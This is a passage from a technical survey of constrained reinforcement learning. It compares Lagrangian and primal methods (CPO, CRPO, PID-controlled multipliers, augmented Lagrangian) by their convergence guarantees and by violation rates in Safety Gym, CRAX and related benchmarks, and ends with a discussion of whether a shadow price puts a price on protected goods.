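The leak adds the damping missing from the one-choice example. With the earlier settings and τ = 0.02, each cycle is about 37% as large as the one before. But λ can settle only where the violation equals τλ. The agent ends near x = 0.55 with λ close to 5 and a cost of 1.1, so it exceeds the limit by τ times the shadow price. A smaller τ reduces this excess but slows the damping, which helps explain why guarantees for the last policy have slower rates than those for averages.

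Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, regularize λ in a similar way and write down what the leak does to the problem. If λ takes its best value for each policy, the learner is maximizing

J(π) − (1/(2τ)) max(0, J_C(π) − d)².

This objective has a fixed quadratic penalty on the excess, and a primal method could maximize it without storing a multiplier. In the example, that also gives x = 0.55. So a Lagrangian method with this leak is another way to solve a primal penalty problem.

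This guarantee covers continuous states and actions and several constraints. It assumes gradient domination, meaning that a policy far from the best must have a large gradient, so training cannot stall at a poor policy. A designer can rarely check this assumption for a neural network.

### The augmented Lagrangian

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, published in May, use a quadratic penalty together with a learned multiplier. For a given λ and a penalty strength β, the policy maximizes

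J(π) − (β/2) max(0, J_C(π) − d + λ/β)².

The weight on cost is then the stored multiplier λ plus a term proportional to the current violation, λ + β(J_C(π) − d), or zero if that sum is negative. Stooke and colleagues added a similar term to damp oscillations. After solving this problem, the algorithm raises λ by β/2 times the violation. If the policy's cost is below the limit, λ falls, but by at most half its value.

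With β = 10, the one-choice example goes as follows:

| Round | λ at the start | x | Cost | Weight on cost | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 1.500 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.625 | 1.250 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.563 | 1.125 | 5 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 4.38 | 0.531 | 1.063 | 5 | 4.69 |

The violation halves each round without oscillating. The weight on cost is already correct in the first round, when the stored λ is still zero, because the penalty supplies all of it. However, every policy exceeds the limit, so convergence of the last policy does not imply that the earlier ones were safe.

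For the tabular case, Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within ε of both the best reward and the constraint limit after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁶. About 1/ε² rounds are enough, but the method must solve each round's problem more accurately than the previous one. The proof assumes that a run can start in any state. For log-linear policies the rate is the same, but the error from the choice of features must be at most of order ε¹⁶, which is 10⁻¹⁶ for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

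The tabular comparison used the Constrained Cliff World environment, with every method's settings chosen by grid search. The augmented Lagrangian method, the regularized method of 2023 and an older method that updates only the multipliers directly all approached the best policy without noticeable oscillation. A fourth method oscillated at first, and a fifth never reached the best policy. The new method's advantage was clearer when 60 features replaced the table, where the regularized method did poorly. PPO with an ordinary learned multiplier did about as well as the new method there, although no theorem covers it. None of these competitors was a primal method, so the experiment does not test whether avoiding a learned multiplier helps.

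### Computing the policy from the multiplier

By October, the same team had a faster method, presented in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It starts from dual descent, which searches for the right λ and finds the best policy for each λ it tries. Without regularization this fails, because several policies tie at the correct λ. An entropy bonus breaks the tie, so λ determines the policy. In the one-choice example with a bonus of weight 0.1, the best policy is x = 0.6 for λ = 4.98, x = 0.5 for λ = 5 and x = 0.4 for λ = 5.02, so even an error of 0.02 in λ changes the cost by 0.2.

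Solving for the best policy at every λ is slow, so Lu and colleagues analyze an algorithm that takes only K policy updates before changing λ. It needs about 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) gradient evaluations. For K = 1, which is an ordinary Lagrangian loop, the exponent is 3.5, and it approaches 2 as K grows. Halving the error takes about 11 times as many gradient evaluations at an exponent of 3.5, compared with 64 times as many at the exponent of 6 from May. The result requires a good first policy but doesn't assume that runs can start anywhere. It also covers log-linear policies, and the error from the features may now be of order ε⁴.

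In its general form, the algorithm discards the training policies at the end and computes the final policy from the last value of the multiplier λ. The multiplier therefore specifies the finished agent as well as aiding training.

### Zero violation and the return of the slack

To remove the remaining violation, a designer can train with a tighter limit, d − κ. If κ is larger than the error in the theorem, the result meets the original limit. The 2022 paper on NPG-PD uses this to prove zero average violation after about 1/ε² updates, though individual policies can still exceed the limit. Its 2023 successor proves zero violation for the last policy.

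Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to visit frequencies, from which they recover a single policy. Their algorithm needs about 1/ε² samples, compared with 1/ε⁵ for Triple-Q, the best earlier method with zero violation. But it uses a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action, while Triple-Q has to reach each state by acting, so some of the improvement may come from the simulator.

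Tightening the limit by κ can lower the best achievable reward. In the one-choice example, κ = 0.1 lowers it from 5 to 4.5, a loss of κ times the shadow price. In general, a mixture that puts weight 1 − κ/φ on the best policy and κ/φ on the strictly feasible policy π̄ meets the tighter limit. The loss is therefore at most κ(J\* − J(π̄))/φ, which is κ times the bound on λ\*.

This applies equally to methods without a learned multiplier. CRPO's theorem does not contain φ because it allows a violation of η. Running CRPO with the limit d − η ensures that every accepted policy meets the original limit d. To keep the extra loss of reward below ε, η must be proportional to εφ. Because η shrinks as 1/√T, the number of updates T grows as 1/(ε²φ²).

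No cleverer algorithm can remove this dependence in general. Bai and colleagues cite a lower bound for zero violation, according to which any method needs on the order of

|S||A| / (φ²(1 − γ)⁵ε²)

samples in the worst case. Halving the slack quadruples this number, whether or not the method has a multiplier.

Other primal methods depend more directly on the same quantities. P3O needs a bound on λ\* to set its penalty coefficient safely, and LB-SGD needs more data as the slack shrinks.

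### The guarantees side by side

In this table, T is the number of updates and ε is the permitted error. The first four methods are primal and the rest are Lagrangian.

| Method | Start and slack | Policies covered | Reward and violation | Neural policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Some step must meet the limit | Every policy | No rate for reward; a fixed bound on the excess, usually too loose to matter | Yes, for ideal updates |
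| Safe gradient flow | Start within the limit | Every policy, with high probability | No rate for reward; runs per update grow as 1/margin² | Smooth policies |
| LB-SGD | Start from a known strictly feasible policy | Every policy for cost, the final one for reward | No violation, with high probability; about 1/ε⁶ samples | Under strong conditions |
| CRPO | Any start, no slack needed | Random draw from accepted policies | 1/√T for both; about 1/ε⁴ samples | Very wide two-layer networks |
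| NPG-PD | Any start, slack needed | Average over training | 1/√T for both; about 1/ε⁴ runs | Smooth policies, with an added error |
| Regularized, 2023 | Slack needed; runs can start in any state | Last policy | About 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations | Log-linear only |
| Augmented Lagrangian, May 2026 | Runs can start in any state | Last policy | About 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations | Log-linear only; the neural version has no proof |
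| Regularized, October 2026 | Good first policy | Last policy | About 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations | Log-linear only |
| Tightened limit with a simulator | Slack needed | One policy, from visit frequencies | Zero violation; about 1/ε² samples | No |

Every entry in the last column is weak. CPO's bound covers ordinary networks but guarantees very little, and the theorems with good rates either restrict the policy class or add an error term that is hard to measure for a deep network.

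### Where the differences come from

Only the first three methods give guarantees about every policy during training. They do so by limiting each step according to the current policy's cost, and two of them need to start from a safe policy. All three still have a multiplier, but they compute it afresh from the current policy. This gives them an advantage over methods with a learned multiplier, which carries over from one update to the next and rises only after violations. Adding up the updates shows that a learned multiplier that starts at zero needs a total violation of at least λ\*/α to reach λ\*. In the one-choice example with α = 1, that total is 5, spread over the first 25 updates.

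This also explains why φ appears in NPG-PD's violation bound but not in CRPO's. When the slack is small, λ\* can be large, and a large λ\* takes longer to learn. CRPO can take many constraint steps in a row without first building up a multiplier, so this difference comes from avoiding a learned multiplier. The difference holds only if the designer tolerates a small violation.

The number of states and actions is a different matter. CRPO's bound contains √(|S||A|) and NPG-PD's does not, which could suggest that switching scales badly. The factor comes from Xu and colleagues' proof. Their inequality for a single step, given in the section on switching, has an error term Gα² with G proportional to |S||A|. For exact evaluation, a standard result on exponential averages, Hoeffding's lemma, allows the smaller constant

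G = c²/(8(1 − γ)⁴),

where c is again the largest reward or cost per step. If the first policy gives all actions equal probability, the rest of the proof then bounds both the lost reward and the violation by c√(2 ln|A|)/((1 − γ)²√T).

In the earlier problem with 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, this guarantees a violation of at most 1 after about 28,000 updates, instead of more than 100 million. NPG-PD's formula gives 360,000 updates for φ = 1 and about 400 million for φ = 0.01. This comparison removes CRPO's apparent disadvantage, but it does not show that CRPO learns faster, because the figures are upper bounds from different proofs.

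Sample counts also depend on how researchers estimate a policy's value. Bai and colleagues list CRPO at 1/ε⁴ samples and NPG-PD at 1/ε², which makes the primal method look far less efficient. CRPO's figure is high because its theorem requires a long inner loop to evaluate each policy. But in the 2022 paper on NPG-PD, the sample-based version of that method also needs 1/ε⁴ runs, so the gap depends largely on which analysis is used for the comparison.

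## Violation rates measured in benchmarks

Most of the guarantees in the previous section are too loose to tell the methods apart, so choosing between them depends on experiments. Training produces a long series of policies, each with its own expected cost, and which method looks safer can depend on the few numbers researchers choose to summarize that series.

### Ways to count a violation

The final cost is the expected cost of the last policy, or an average over the last part of training. It matters most when training takes place in a simulator and only the finished agent can do harm. If the agent learns in the real world, violations during training matter too, and researchers measure them in several ways:

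- Violation frequency is the share of policies that exceed the limit.
- Cumulative excess adds up or averages the amounts by which policies exceed the limit, counting policies below it as zero.
- Time to safety is the number of updates between the start of a violation and the return to the limit.
- Cost rate is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps, including cost that the limit allows.

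The one-choice example shows how much this matters. Earlier sections followed two methods around their cycles in that example, one with a learned multiplier and one that switches between reward and constraint steps (CRPO). Both cycles repeat without settling:

| Measure | Learned multiplier | CRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Final cost, depending on when training stops | 0.68 to 1.32 | 1.00 to 1.02 |
| Share of policies over the limit of 1 | about 1/2 | 5/6 |
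| Average excess per policy | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Time to safety | about 50 updates | 5 updates |
| Average cost | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The learned multiplier gives less frequent violations and a very slightly lower average cost, but CRPO's average excess and time to safety are each a tenth of the learned multiplier's.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the cost rate. They argue that it corresponds directly to the number of unsafe events, and that equal costs usually mean equal risk, whether or not the policy was within its limit at the time. They concede that a training run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

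Averages over training runs can also hide violations. In a task where a point mass moves in circles, Spoor and colleagues report that one method's final cost averaged 23.4 across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.6. That average is below the limit of 25, but if the runs roughly follow a normal distribution, about four in ten ended above the limit.

### The 2019 Safety Gym study

OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in November 2019. Ray and colleagues used its 18 constrained tasks to compare CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, which both learn a multiplier. The first takes trust-region steps, and the second takes PPO's clipped steps. A point mass, a car and a four-legged robot each had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with either few or many hazards. The layout changed in every episode, so an agent could not memorize a safe route.

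An unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Each method had three training runs per task. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, relative to PPO without a limit:

| Method | Final reward | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
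| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO kept to its limits less well than the Lagrangian methods did. It removed about half of the amount by which unconstrained TRPO exceeded the limits, while TRPO-Lagrangian removed 98%. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian take the same kind of step, so they differ mainly in how they set λ. Achiam and colleagues had made almost the same comparison in 2017 and concluded that CPO enforced its constraints successfully. The 2019 paper, which Achiam also co-wrote, states that its result contradicts the earlier one.

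Ray and colleagues blame CPO's approximation errors and infer that the new tasks are harder than those used in earlier tests of CPO. Lagrangian methods also use approximations, but they adjust their multiplier λ according to the measured cost. If errors keep the true cost above the limit, λ rises until the cost comes down, whatever the source of the errors. CPO computes λ from scratch at every update, so it can repeat the same error without correcting for it.

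The lack of cost shaping probably contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because CPO came close to its constraint limits in 2017 without cost shaping. Ray and colleagues tuned every method by hand and warn that the results may not show any of them at its best.

The results differ widely between robots. With the point mass, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's reward and exceeded the limit by 1% as much. With the four-legged robot, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which was trained without one. The Lagrangian methods stayed within the limit, but only because they hardly learned the task, earning at most 5% of PPO's reward.

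Ray and colleagues add that methods of this type can reduce violations during training only up to a point, because an agent that discards old data has to keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning about them. They therefore consider methods with a memory or a learned model of the world more promising for safe training.

In a 2021 thesis, Achiam wrote that the benchmark had exposed CPO's limits and prompted a shift to work on multipliers with a better controller. Achiam also described the benchmark's hazards as crude. A good score on the benchmark is evidence that a learning procedure is well designed, but not that a system is safe to deploy.

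### PID-controlled multipliers

The better controller is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller of Stooke and colleagues, who add damping terms to the ordinary running total of violations. In the form that Spoor and colleagues use, it sets

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × running total + K_D × latest rise in cost).

The current excess is J_C(π) − d, which is negative below the limit. The first term raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost drops below. The last term raises λ while the cost is rising, even if the policy is still within the limit, and has no effect when the cost falls. When the cost settles at the limit, both terms are zero and λ comes entirely from the running total. With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula is essentially the ordinary update.

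This is still a learned multiplier, because the algorithm stores the running total between updates. The extra terms reduce the multiplier's lag, the weakness primal methods avoid altogether. Comparing primal methods with an undamped multiplier therefore overstates the benefit of giving up the multiplier.

### CRAX

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a much faster set of robot tasks and used it to compare seven constrained methods. Only one of the methods, a simple baseline with a fixed penalty, is their own. The set has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, 24 in all, and the constraint limit is always 25. In the point-mass tasks, the agent reaches goals, pushes a block or moves in circles. Other robots have to respect a speed limit, crouch under a ceiling, step around hazards, walk without using certain legs or reach for a target.

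Each method had ten training runs per task, with 500 million steps per run. The table counts a task as safe if the average cost of the final policies was below 25. The next column, calculated from the published costs, also accepts a small excess of up to 2:

| Method | Weight on cost | Safe tasks | Safe with a cost of up to 27 | Tasks with the highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned | 96% | 100% | 2 |
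| FOCOPS | Learned | 83% | 96% | 6 |
| PPO with PID control | Learned | 79% | 100% | 1 |
| P3O | Adjusted penalty on the excess | 71% | 88% | 8 |
| CRPO | None | 58% | 88% | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed weight of 1 | Fixed | 50% | 50% | 1 |

FOCOPS is a trust-region method, but it stores a multiplier and updates it with a learning rate, so it belongs with the Lagrangian methods. P3O is a borderline case. Its penalty applies only to the excess over the limit, as in the original method, but this version multiplies the coefficient κ by 1.1 or 0.9 during training, which makes κ a learned multiplier by the definition used here. CRPO is the only method in the table that enforces the limit without any weight.

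CRPO's low score depends heavily on the strict cutoff. It exceeded the limit in ten tasks, but by at most 1.3 in seven of them. Tomilin and colleagues set CRPO's tolerance to zero, so it switched exactly at the limit, and the one-choice example shows why such an agent stays slightly above it. Switching at 23 or 24 might have prevented most of these violations, at some loss of reward.

The other three misses were larger. CRPO's final costs were 29, 30 and 36 at the three levels of the task in which a humanoid had to respect a speed limit. Unconstrained PPO had costs between 607 and 1,245 on the same levels, so CRPO removed at least 98% of the excess. This would count as a success under the relative measure in the Safety Gym study. CRPO also earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian at every level, and more than three times as much at the hardest one.

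The fixed weight gains nothing from the looser cutoff because it doesn't aim at the limit. Its final costs ranged from 0.4 to 418.

A low cost does not always show that a method handles constraints well. In three of the 24 tasks, PPO met the limit even though it does not take the limit into account. At the hardest level of the task with restricted legs, all the methods that adjust to the limit had a cost of at most 1.6, but they earned almost no reward because their agents had not learned to walk.

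Violations during training differ from those at the end. For the easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues measured the average excess over the whole of training for four of the methods. P3O learned fastest on average, but it had the largest excess in every task except the circle. In the humanoid speed task, its excess averaged more than 25, so its average cost was more than double the limit. Every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit at some point in this task, but all four met it by the end. PID control produced less excess than the ordinary multiplier in every task where either method had any.

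These figures do not include CRPO. The study therefore shows that PID control reduces violations during training, but not whether switching reduces them further.

### How often violations occur and how long they last

Belouadah and colleagues proposed CSPO, which strengthens a learned multiplier during violations, and tested it against eleven other methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Each method had five runs of 10 million steps under a limit of 25. Since CSPO is their own method, its results need independent confirmation. Their comparison among the older methods is more informative because they had no obvious stake in which of these did better.

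The following table gives average costs over the last fifth of training in the four navigation tasks. CPO, C-TRPO (the trust-region method with a barrier) and IPO (the logarithmic barrier method) are primal, and the last two columns are for learned multipliers:

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | IPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass reaching goals | 26.9 | 24.8 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 25.1 |
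| Point mass pressing buttons | 25.0 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| Car reaching goals | 27.4 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| Car pressing buttons | 33.3 | 34.8 | 34.7 | 25.8 | 32.7 |

PPO-Lagrangian had a lower final cost than the primal methods in all four tasks. CPO did much better here than in the Safety Gym study, though it still ended more than 8 over the limit in the hardest task. In the speed tasks, the trust-region methods were often well below the limit. With the four-legged robot, for example, the final cost was 19.6 for CPO, 18.0 for C-TRPO and 24.3 for PPO-Lagrangian.

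Belouadah and colleagues also counted how many epochs, or training rounds of 20,000 steps, ended above the limit, and how many epochs an average violation lasted. They give these figures only for methods that learn a multiplier. CSPO had the shortest violations in six of the nine tasks. For the ordinary and the PID-controlled multiplier, the results in five of the tasks were:

| Task | Epochs over the limit, ordinary | PID | Time to safety in epochs, ordinary | PID |
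|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass reaching goals | 112 | 144 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Car pressing buttons | 214 | 108 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Four-legged robot, speed | 122 | 135 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Hopping robot, speed | 83 | 114 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Humanoid, speed | 140 | 124 | 9.7 | 6.5 |

PID control usually led to more frequent but shorter violations than the ordinary multiplier. In seven of the nine tasks, the method with fewer violations had longer ones. PID control would suit a system that overheats if it stays above its limit for long, while the ordinary multiplier might be better if each violation does the same harm however long it lasts.

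Their definition of violation frequency ignores the first 30% of training. This excludes the period when every policy is still poor, but a multiplier that starts near zero has also had the least time to rise then, so the measure leaves out much of the problem that led Achiam and colleagues to develop CPO.

### Automatic updates and the best fixed weight

Poor tuning could make multipliers look worse than they are. To find out how good a multiplier can be, Spoor and colleagues picked the best fixed weight for each cost limit from their sweep, which covered values from 0.1 to 10. They then compared it with the ordinary update and with PID control. The table gives reward and final cost in the four point-mass navigation tasks, averaged over ten runs of 35 million steps:

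| Task | Limit | Best fixed weight | Ordinary update | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving in circles | 10 | 43.4, cost 3.9 | 42.4, cost 9.6 | 41.3, cost 4.1 |
| Reaching goals | 10 | 5.8, cost 8.5 | 6.6, cost 9.1 | 22.3, cost 27.5 |
| Pressing buttons | 10 | 0.3, cost 11.4 | 0.5, cost 7.8 | 3.8, cost 15.6 |
| Pushing a box | 10 | 0.9, cost 11.9 | 0.6, cost 8.9 | 2.0, cost 10.7 |
| Moving in circles | 25 | 45.2, cost 4.8 | 41.8, cost 19.9 | 46.1, cost 23.4 |
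| Reaching goals | 25 | 23.8, cost 25.5 | 22.8, cost 25.5 | 24.7, cost 30.8 |
| Pressing buttons | 25 | 3.8, cost 14.1 | 5.6, cost 26.7 | 5.4, cost 24.9 |
| Pushing a box | 25 | 5.0, cost 28.1 | 4.4, cost 25.4 | 5.5, cost 20.4 |

Under the limit of 10, the ordinary update met the limit in all four tasks and had the best safe reward in three. Under the limit of 25, it met the limit only in the circle task, and PID control had the best safe reward in three tasks. No method met the limit of 25 when the agent had to reach goals. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method wins consistently and that researchers should test methods under several limits. A benchmark with a single limit, such as Safety Gym's 25, could easily favour one method by accident.

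The fixed weight met the limit in only half of the cases, even though Spoor and colleagues chose it after seeing the results of the sweep. It also left much of the allowance unused in the circle task, with a cost of about 4 under a limit of 10 and about 5 under a limit of 25. Automatic updates earned only slightly less reward, so the learning rule itself does not seem to be a large handicap by the end of training.

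The PID results are less conclusive than they look because the proportional term can have provided little damping. K_P and K_I were both 0.0001, so a cost 25 above the limit added only 0.0025 to λ through the proportional term, whereas the weights in the sweep ranged from 0.1 to 10. A larger coefficient might have prevented the violation in the goal task under the limit of 10, where the cost was almost three times the limit.

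### How much of the difference is tuning

PID control also gave very different results in two studies that used the Omnisafe library. For a point mass reaching goals under a cost limit of 25, Belouadah and colleagues report a reward of 6.4 and a cost of 25.1, while Spoor and colleagues report 24.7 and 30.8. The tasks were probably similar, since the ordinary update earned a reward of about 22 in one study and 23 in the other. The length of training also differed, but the controller's settings are the more likely reason for the gap. A primal method compared with PID control on this task would look far better at earning reward in the first study, and far better at respecting the limit in the second.

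The effect of the multiplier's starting value gives a rough idea of how much tuning matters for violations during training. In the safe gradient flow navigation experiments described earlier, starting λ at 4 instead of 0 closed about four fifths of the gap to CPO in the share of safe policies. The tasks were small, and further tuning of the step sizes might have closed more of the gap.

Final costs seem to depend less on tuning. Tomilin and colleagues tried learning rates of 3, 10 and 30 for the multiplier. The final cost stayed within 0.5 of the limit at all three rates when the agent had to reach goals or push a block, and was between 22 and 28 when a robot arm had to reach a target. Belouadah and colleagues found PPO-Lagrangian more sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate and starting value, but their runs had a fiftieth as many steps, which gives a multiplier with a poor start less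 time to recover.

Settings unrelated to constraints had a larger effect on reward. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's reward for pushing a block rose from 25 to 81 while its cost stayed at about 25. PID control and P3O improved by similar amounts. All three overtook FOCOPS, which had looked clearly superior before the change, with a reward of 50. A new method's 20% advantage in reward over its competitors at the same cost could therefore come from a setting unrelated to how it handles the limit.

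The precision of these averages also depends on the number of training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the easiest level and checked how precise the average would have been with fewer runs. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average with three runs, as in the Safety Gym study, and about 22% with five, the usual number in this field. In two tasks, the three-run interval was narrower than the 20-run interval because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Small differences between methods in a five-run comparison may therefore be noise, but the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods in the Safety Gym study is large and averaged over 18 tasks.

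Achiam's thesis describes a similar pattern in research on exploration. New reward bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states seemed to bring steady progress, but a later comparison with more equal tuning found that much of it was illusory. The thesis does not extend this conclusion to constraints.

The evidence suggests that tuning explains most of the advantage primal methods have shown in final cost, since learned multipliers usually do as well or better in comparisons run by researchers with no method to promote. Violations during training are different, because finding a better starting value for the multiplier usually requires earlier training runs. These runs do no harm in a simulator, but on a physical robot they may cause the accidents that the tuning is supposed to prevent. CPO and CRPO can respond to the first violation without such runs.

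None of these studies measures that advantage properly, which would require tuning both kinds of method equally and recording every violation from the first update. Tomilin and colleagues come closest, but they left CRPO out of both their tuning experiments and their measurements during training.

### Operations problems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) instead has nine industrial planning tasks, such as scheduling power stations, blending fuels and managing stock in a supply chain. Many of them mix yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to switch on a generator, with continuous ones, such as how much power it should produce. Tests of several constrained algorithms from Omnisafe found some tasks tractable and others beyond current methods.

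A violation in these tasks is often something other than a collision. In the two factory scheduling tasks, for instance, the simulator corrects an infeasible plan before carrying it out and adds a cost based on the size of the correction, so the agent can have a high cost even though no machine exceeds its capacity. A total cost can also combine several kinds of violation, such as overfull storage and a fuel blend that fails its quality standard. Any limit on that total lets the agent trade more of one kind for less of another.

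The designer also decides which outcomes affect the reward and which count as costs. When the agent schedules power stations, unmet electricity demand reduces the reward, so the task sets a fixed penalty for a power cut. When the agent plans new power stations, unmet demand counts as a cost. A primal method would avoid a learned multiplier in both tasks, but it would leave the fixed penalty in the scheduling task unchanged.

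### Results by method and task

The table below gives the range of final costs under a limit of 25 for the two types of task that both recent benchmarks include. One type is navigation, which involves goals, buttons, boxes or circles, and the other penalizes speed. Costs from different studies are not directly comparable because the tasks and training lengths differ.

| Family | Method | Study | Navigation | Speed limits |
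|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust region | CPO | Belouadah and colleagues | 25.0 to 33.3 | 18.3 to 28.1 for three robots |
| Trust region with a barrier | C-TRPO | Belouadah and colleagues | 24.8 to 34.8 | 15.3 to 23.2 |
| Projection | PCPO | Belouadah and colleagues | 27.1 for a point mass reaching goals | 14.7 to 22.5 for three robots |
| Switching | CRPO | Tomilin and colleagues | 24.4 to 26.3 | 29.0 to 36.3 |
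| Barrier | IPO | Belouadah and colleagues | 27.1 to 34.7 | 23.8 to 30.4 |
| Penalty on the excess | P3O, adjusted coefficient | Tomilin and colleagues | 23.4 to 29.0 | 18.1 to 19.7 |
| Learned multiplier | PPO-Lagrangian | Belouadah and colleagues | 22.0 to 26.8 | 22.6 to 30.5 |
| Learned multiplier | PPO-Lagrangian | Tomilin and colleagues | 7.3 to 25.3 | 12.0 to 14.5 |
| PID-controlled multiplier | PPO with PID control | Belouadah and colleagues | 24.0 to 32.7 | 21.4 to 26.4 |
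| PID-controlled multiplier | PPO with PID control | Tomilin and colleagues | 19.9 to 26.5 | 4.2 to 14.3 |

Trust-region methods tend to stay below the limit in speed tasks and exceed it in navigation tasks. This may be because speed depends directly on the agent's actions, while navigation cost depends on a layout that changes every episode, which makes CPO's estimates noisier. CRPO tends to do the opposite, though its speed results come from a single robot.

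In navigation tasks, the ordinary learned multiplier has the best record for final cost. No method is consistently best in speed tasks, where the learned multiplier was well within the cost limit in one study and up to 5.5 over it in the other. No method is consistently best for reward either. P3O or FOCOPS had the highest safe reward in 14 of the 24 CRAX tasks, but the clipping experiment shows that this ranking can easily change.

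## Whether a computed multiplier is a price on a protected good

An agent that never exceeds its cost limit may still trouble someone who thinks that certain goods should have no price. Philosophers and psychologists have explained this objection to pricing in different ways, and a multiplier is objectionable under some of their accounts but not others.

### Goods that people refuse to exchange

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that refusing to sell a friendship is part of being a friend. As Chang (2001) reconstructs the argument in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, a friend indignantly refuses an offer of money for the friendship, and this reaction expresses a belief about how the two compare in worth. The belief can hardly be that the money is worth more, or exactly as much. Raz thinks it can't be that the friendship is worth more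 either, because friends would then be glad to buy friendships at a good price, and they are not. The remaining possibility is the belief that friendship and money are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

An infinite weight on friendship would misrepresent Raz's view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, Raz denies that companionship outranks money, because if it did, anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. Raz holds that such a person makes no mistake but is incapable of companionship.

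Raz's examples also show that people object to some exchanges much more than to others. Many who would never take cash to end a friendship will move away from a friend for a better-paid job. Most people would refuse a lump sum for exposure to a carcinogen, yet many accept higher wages for work that exposes them to one.

Chang doubts that being a friend requires believing that friendship and money are incomparable. A person can think that a friendship is worth more than a dollar and still be a friend. If someone who has never considered the question decides that the two can be compared, their past friendships were still friendships.

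In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguishes a goal of minimizing rights violations from a side constraint against committing them. If punishing an innocent person would calm a mob that is about to kill several others, someone with the goal has a reason to punish, but the side constraint forbids it. He also describes a mixed view, on which a person pursues a goal as far as possible without violating any constraint.

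The mixed view looks much like a CMDP, and Nozick refers readers to a 1968 textbook on solving constrained problems with penalty functions. But Nozick's constraints apply to acts, whereas the limit in a CMDP applies to an average. In the one-choice example, where a risky action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 2 under a limit of 1, the limit restricts how often the agent may take the risky action without forbidding any act.

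Psychologists have studied how people react when someone weighs a protected good against money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. Weighing a sacred value against money is a taboo trade-off, and weighing it against another sacred value is a tragic trade-off.

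In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Participants rated their outrage on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 1.5 when the director quickly chose to save the boy and 3.4 when the director did so after long thought. When the choice was between two sick children, long thought reduced the average from about 4.4 to 3.2.

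Some people might object to calculating a multiplier for human lives, even if the agent always stays within its limit. Switching between reward and constraint steps would partly satisfy them, since nobody has to calculate the multiplier those steps imply. But the method can still trade lives against reward implicitly. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

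### What the shadow price measures

An economist could reply that the price exists even if no one calculates it. In the one-choice example, a designer who could tighten the limit from 1 to 0.9 but keeps it at 1 has chosen 0.5 units of reward over the extra safety. Tetlock and colleagues similarly warn that people's choices may contradict their claim to give a sacred value infinite weight.

The opposing answer is that the multiplier measures how much reward is given up to respect the limit, and that knowing this amount is not a reason to breach it. A judge who refuses bribes may know exactly how much money the refusals have cost and still be unwilling to sell a verdict.

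One of Nozick's examples helps to separate the two answers. Someone lends you a tool but forbids a certain use of it unless the gain exceeds a stated amount. That amount works as a price, because a large enough gain releases you from the condition. If the lender allows no exceptions, you can still calculate what you lose by complying, but no gain entitles you to break the condition. The question for a constrained agent is therefore whether a larger reward would lead it to do more harm.

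### Multiplying the reward by ten

Suppose that the risky action in the one-choice example earns 100 instead of 10, while its cost and the limit stay the same. The best policy is still x = 0.5, because the agent still wants as much risk as the limit allows. The shadow price rises from 5 to 50. The methods respond as follows, with the same settings as in earlier sections:

| Method | Reward of 10 | Reward of 100 |
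|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 6 on all cost | x = 0 | x = 1 |
| Exact penalty of 6 on the excess | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
| Logarithmic barrier, t = 20 | x = 0.495 | x = 0.4995 |
| CPO | x = 0.5, λ = 5 | x = 0.5, λ = 50 |
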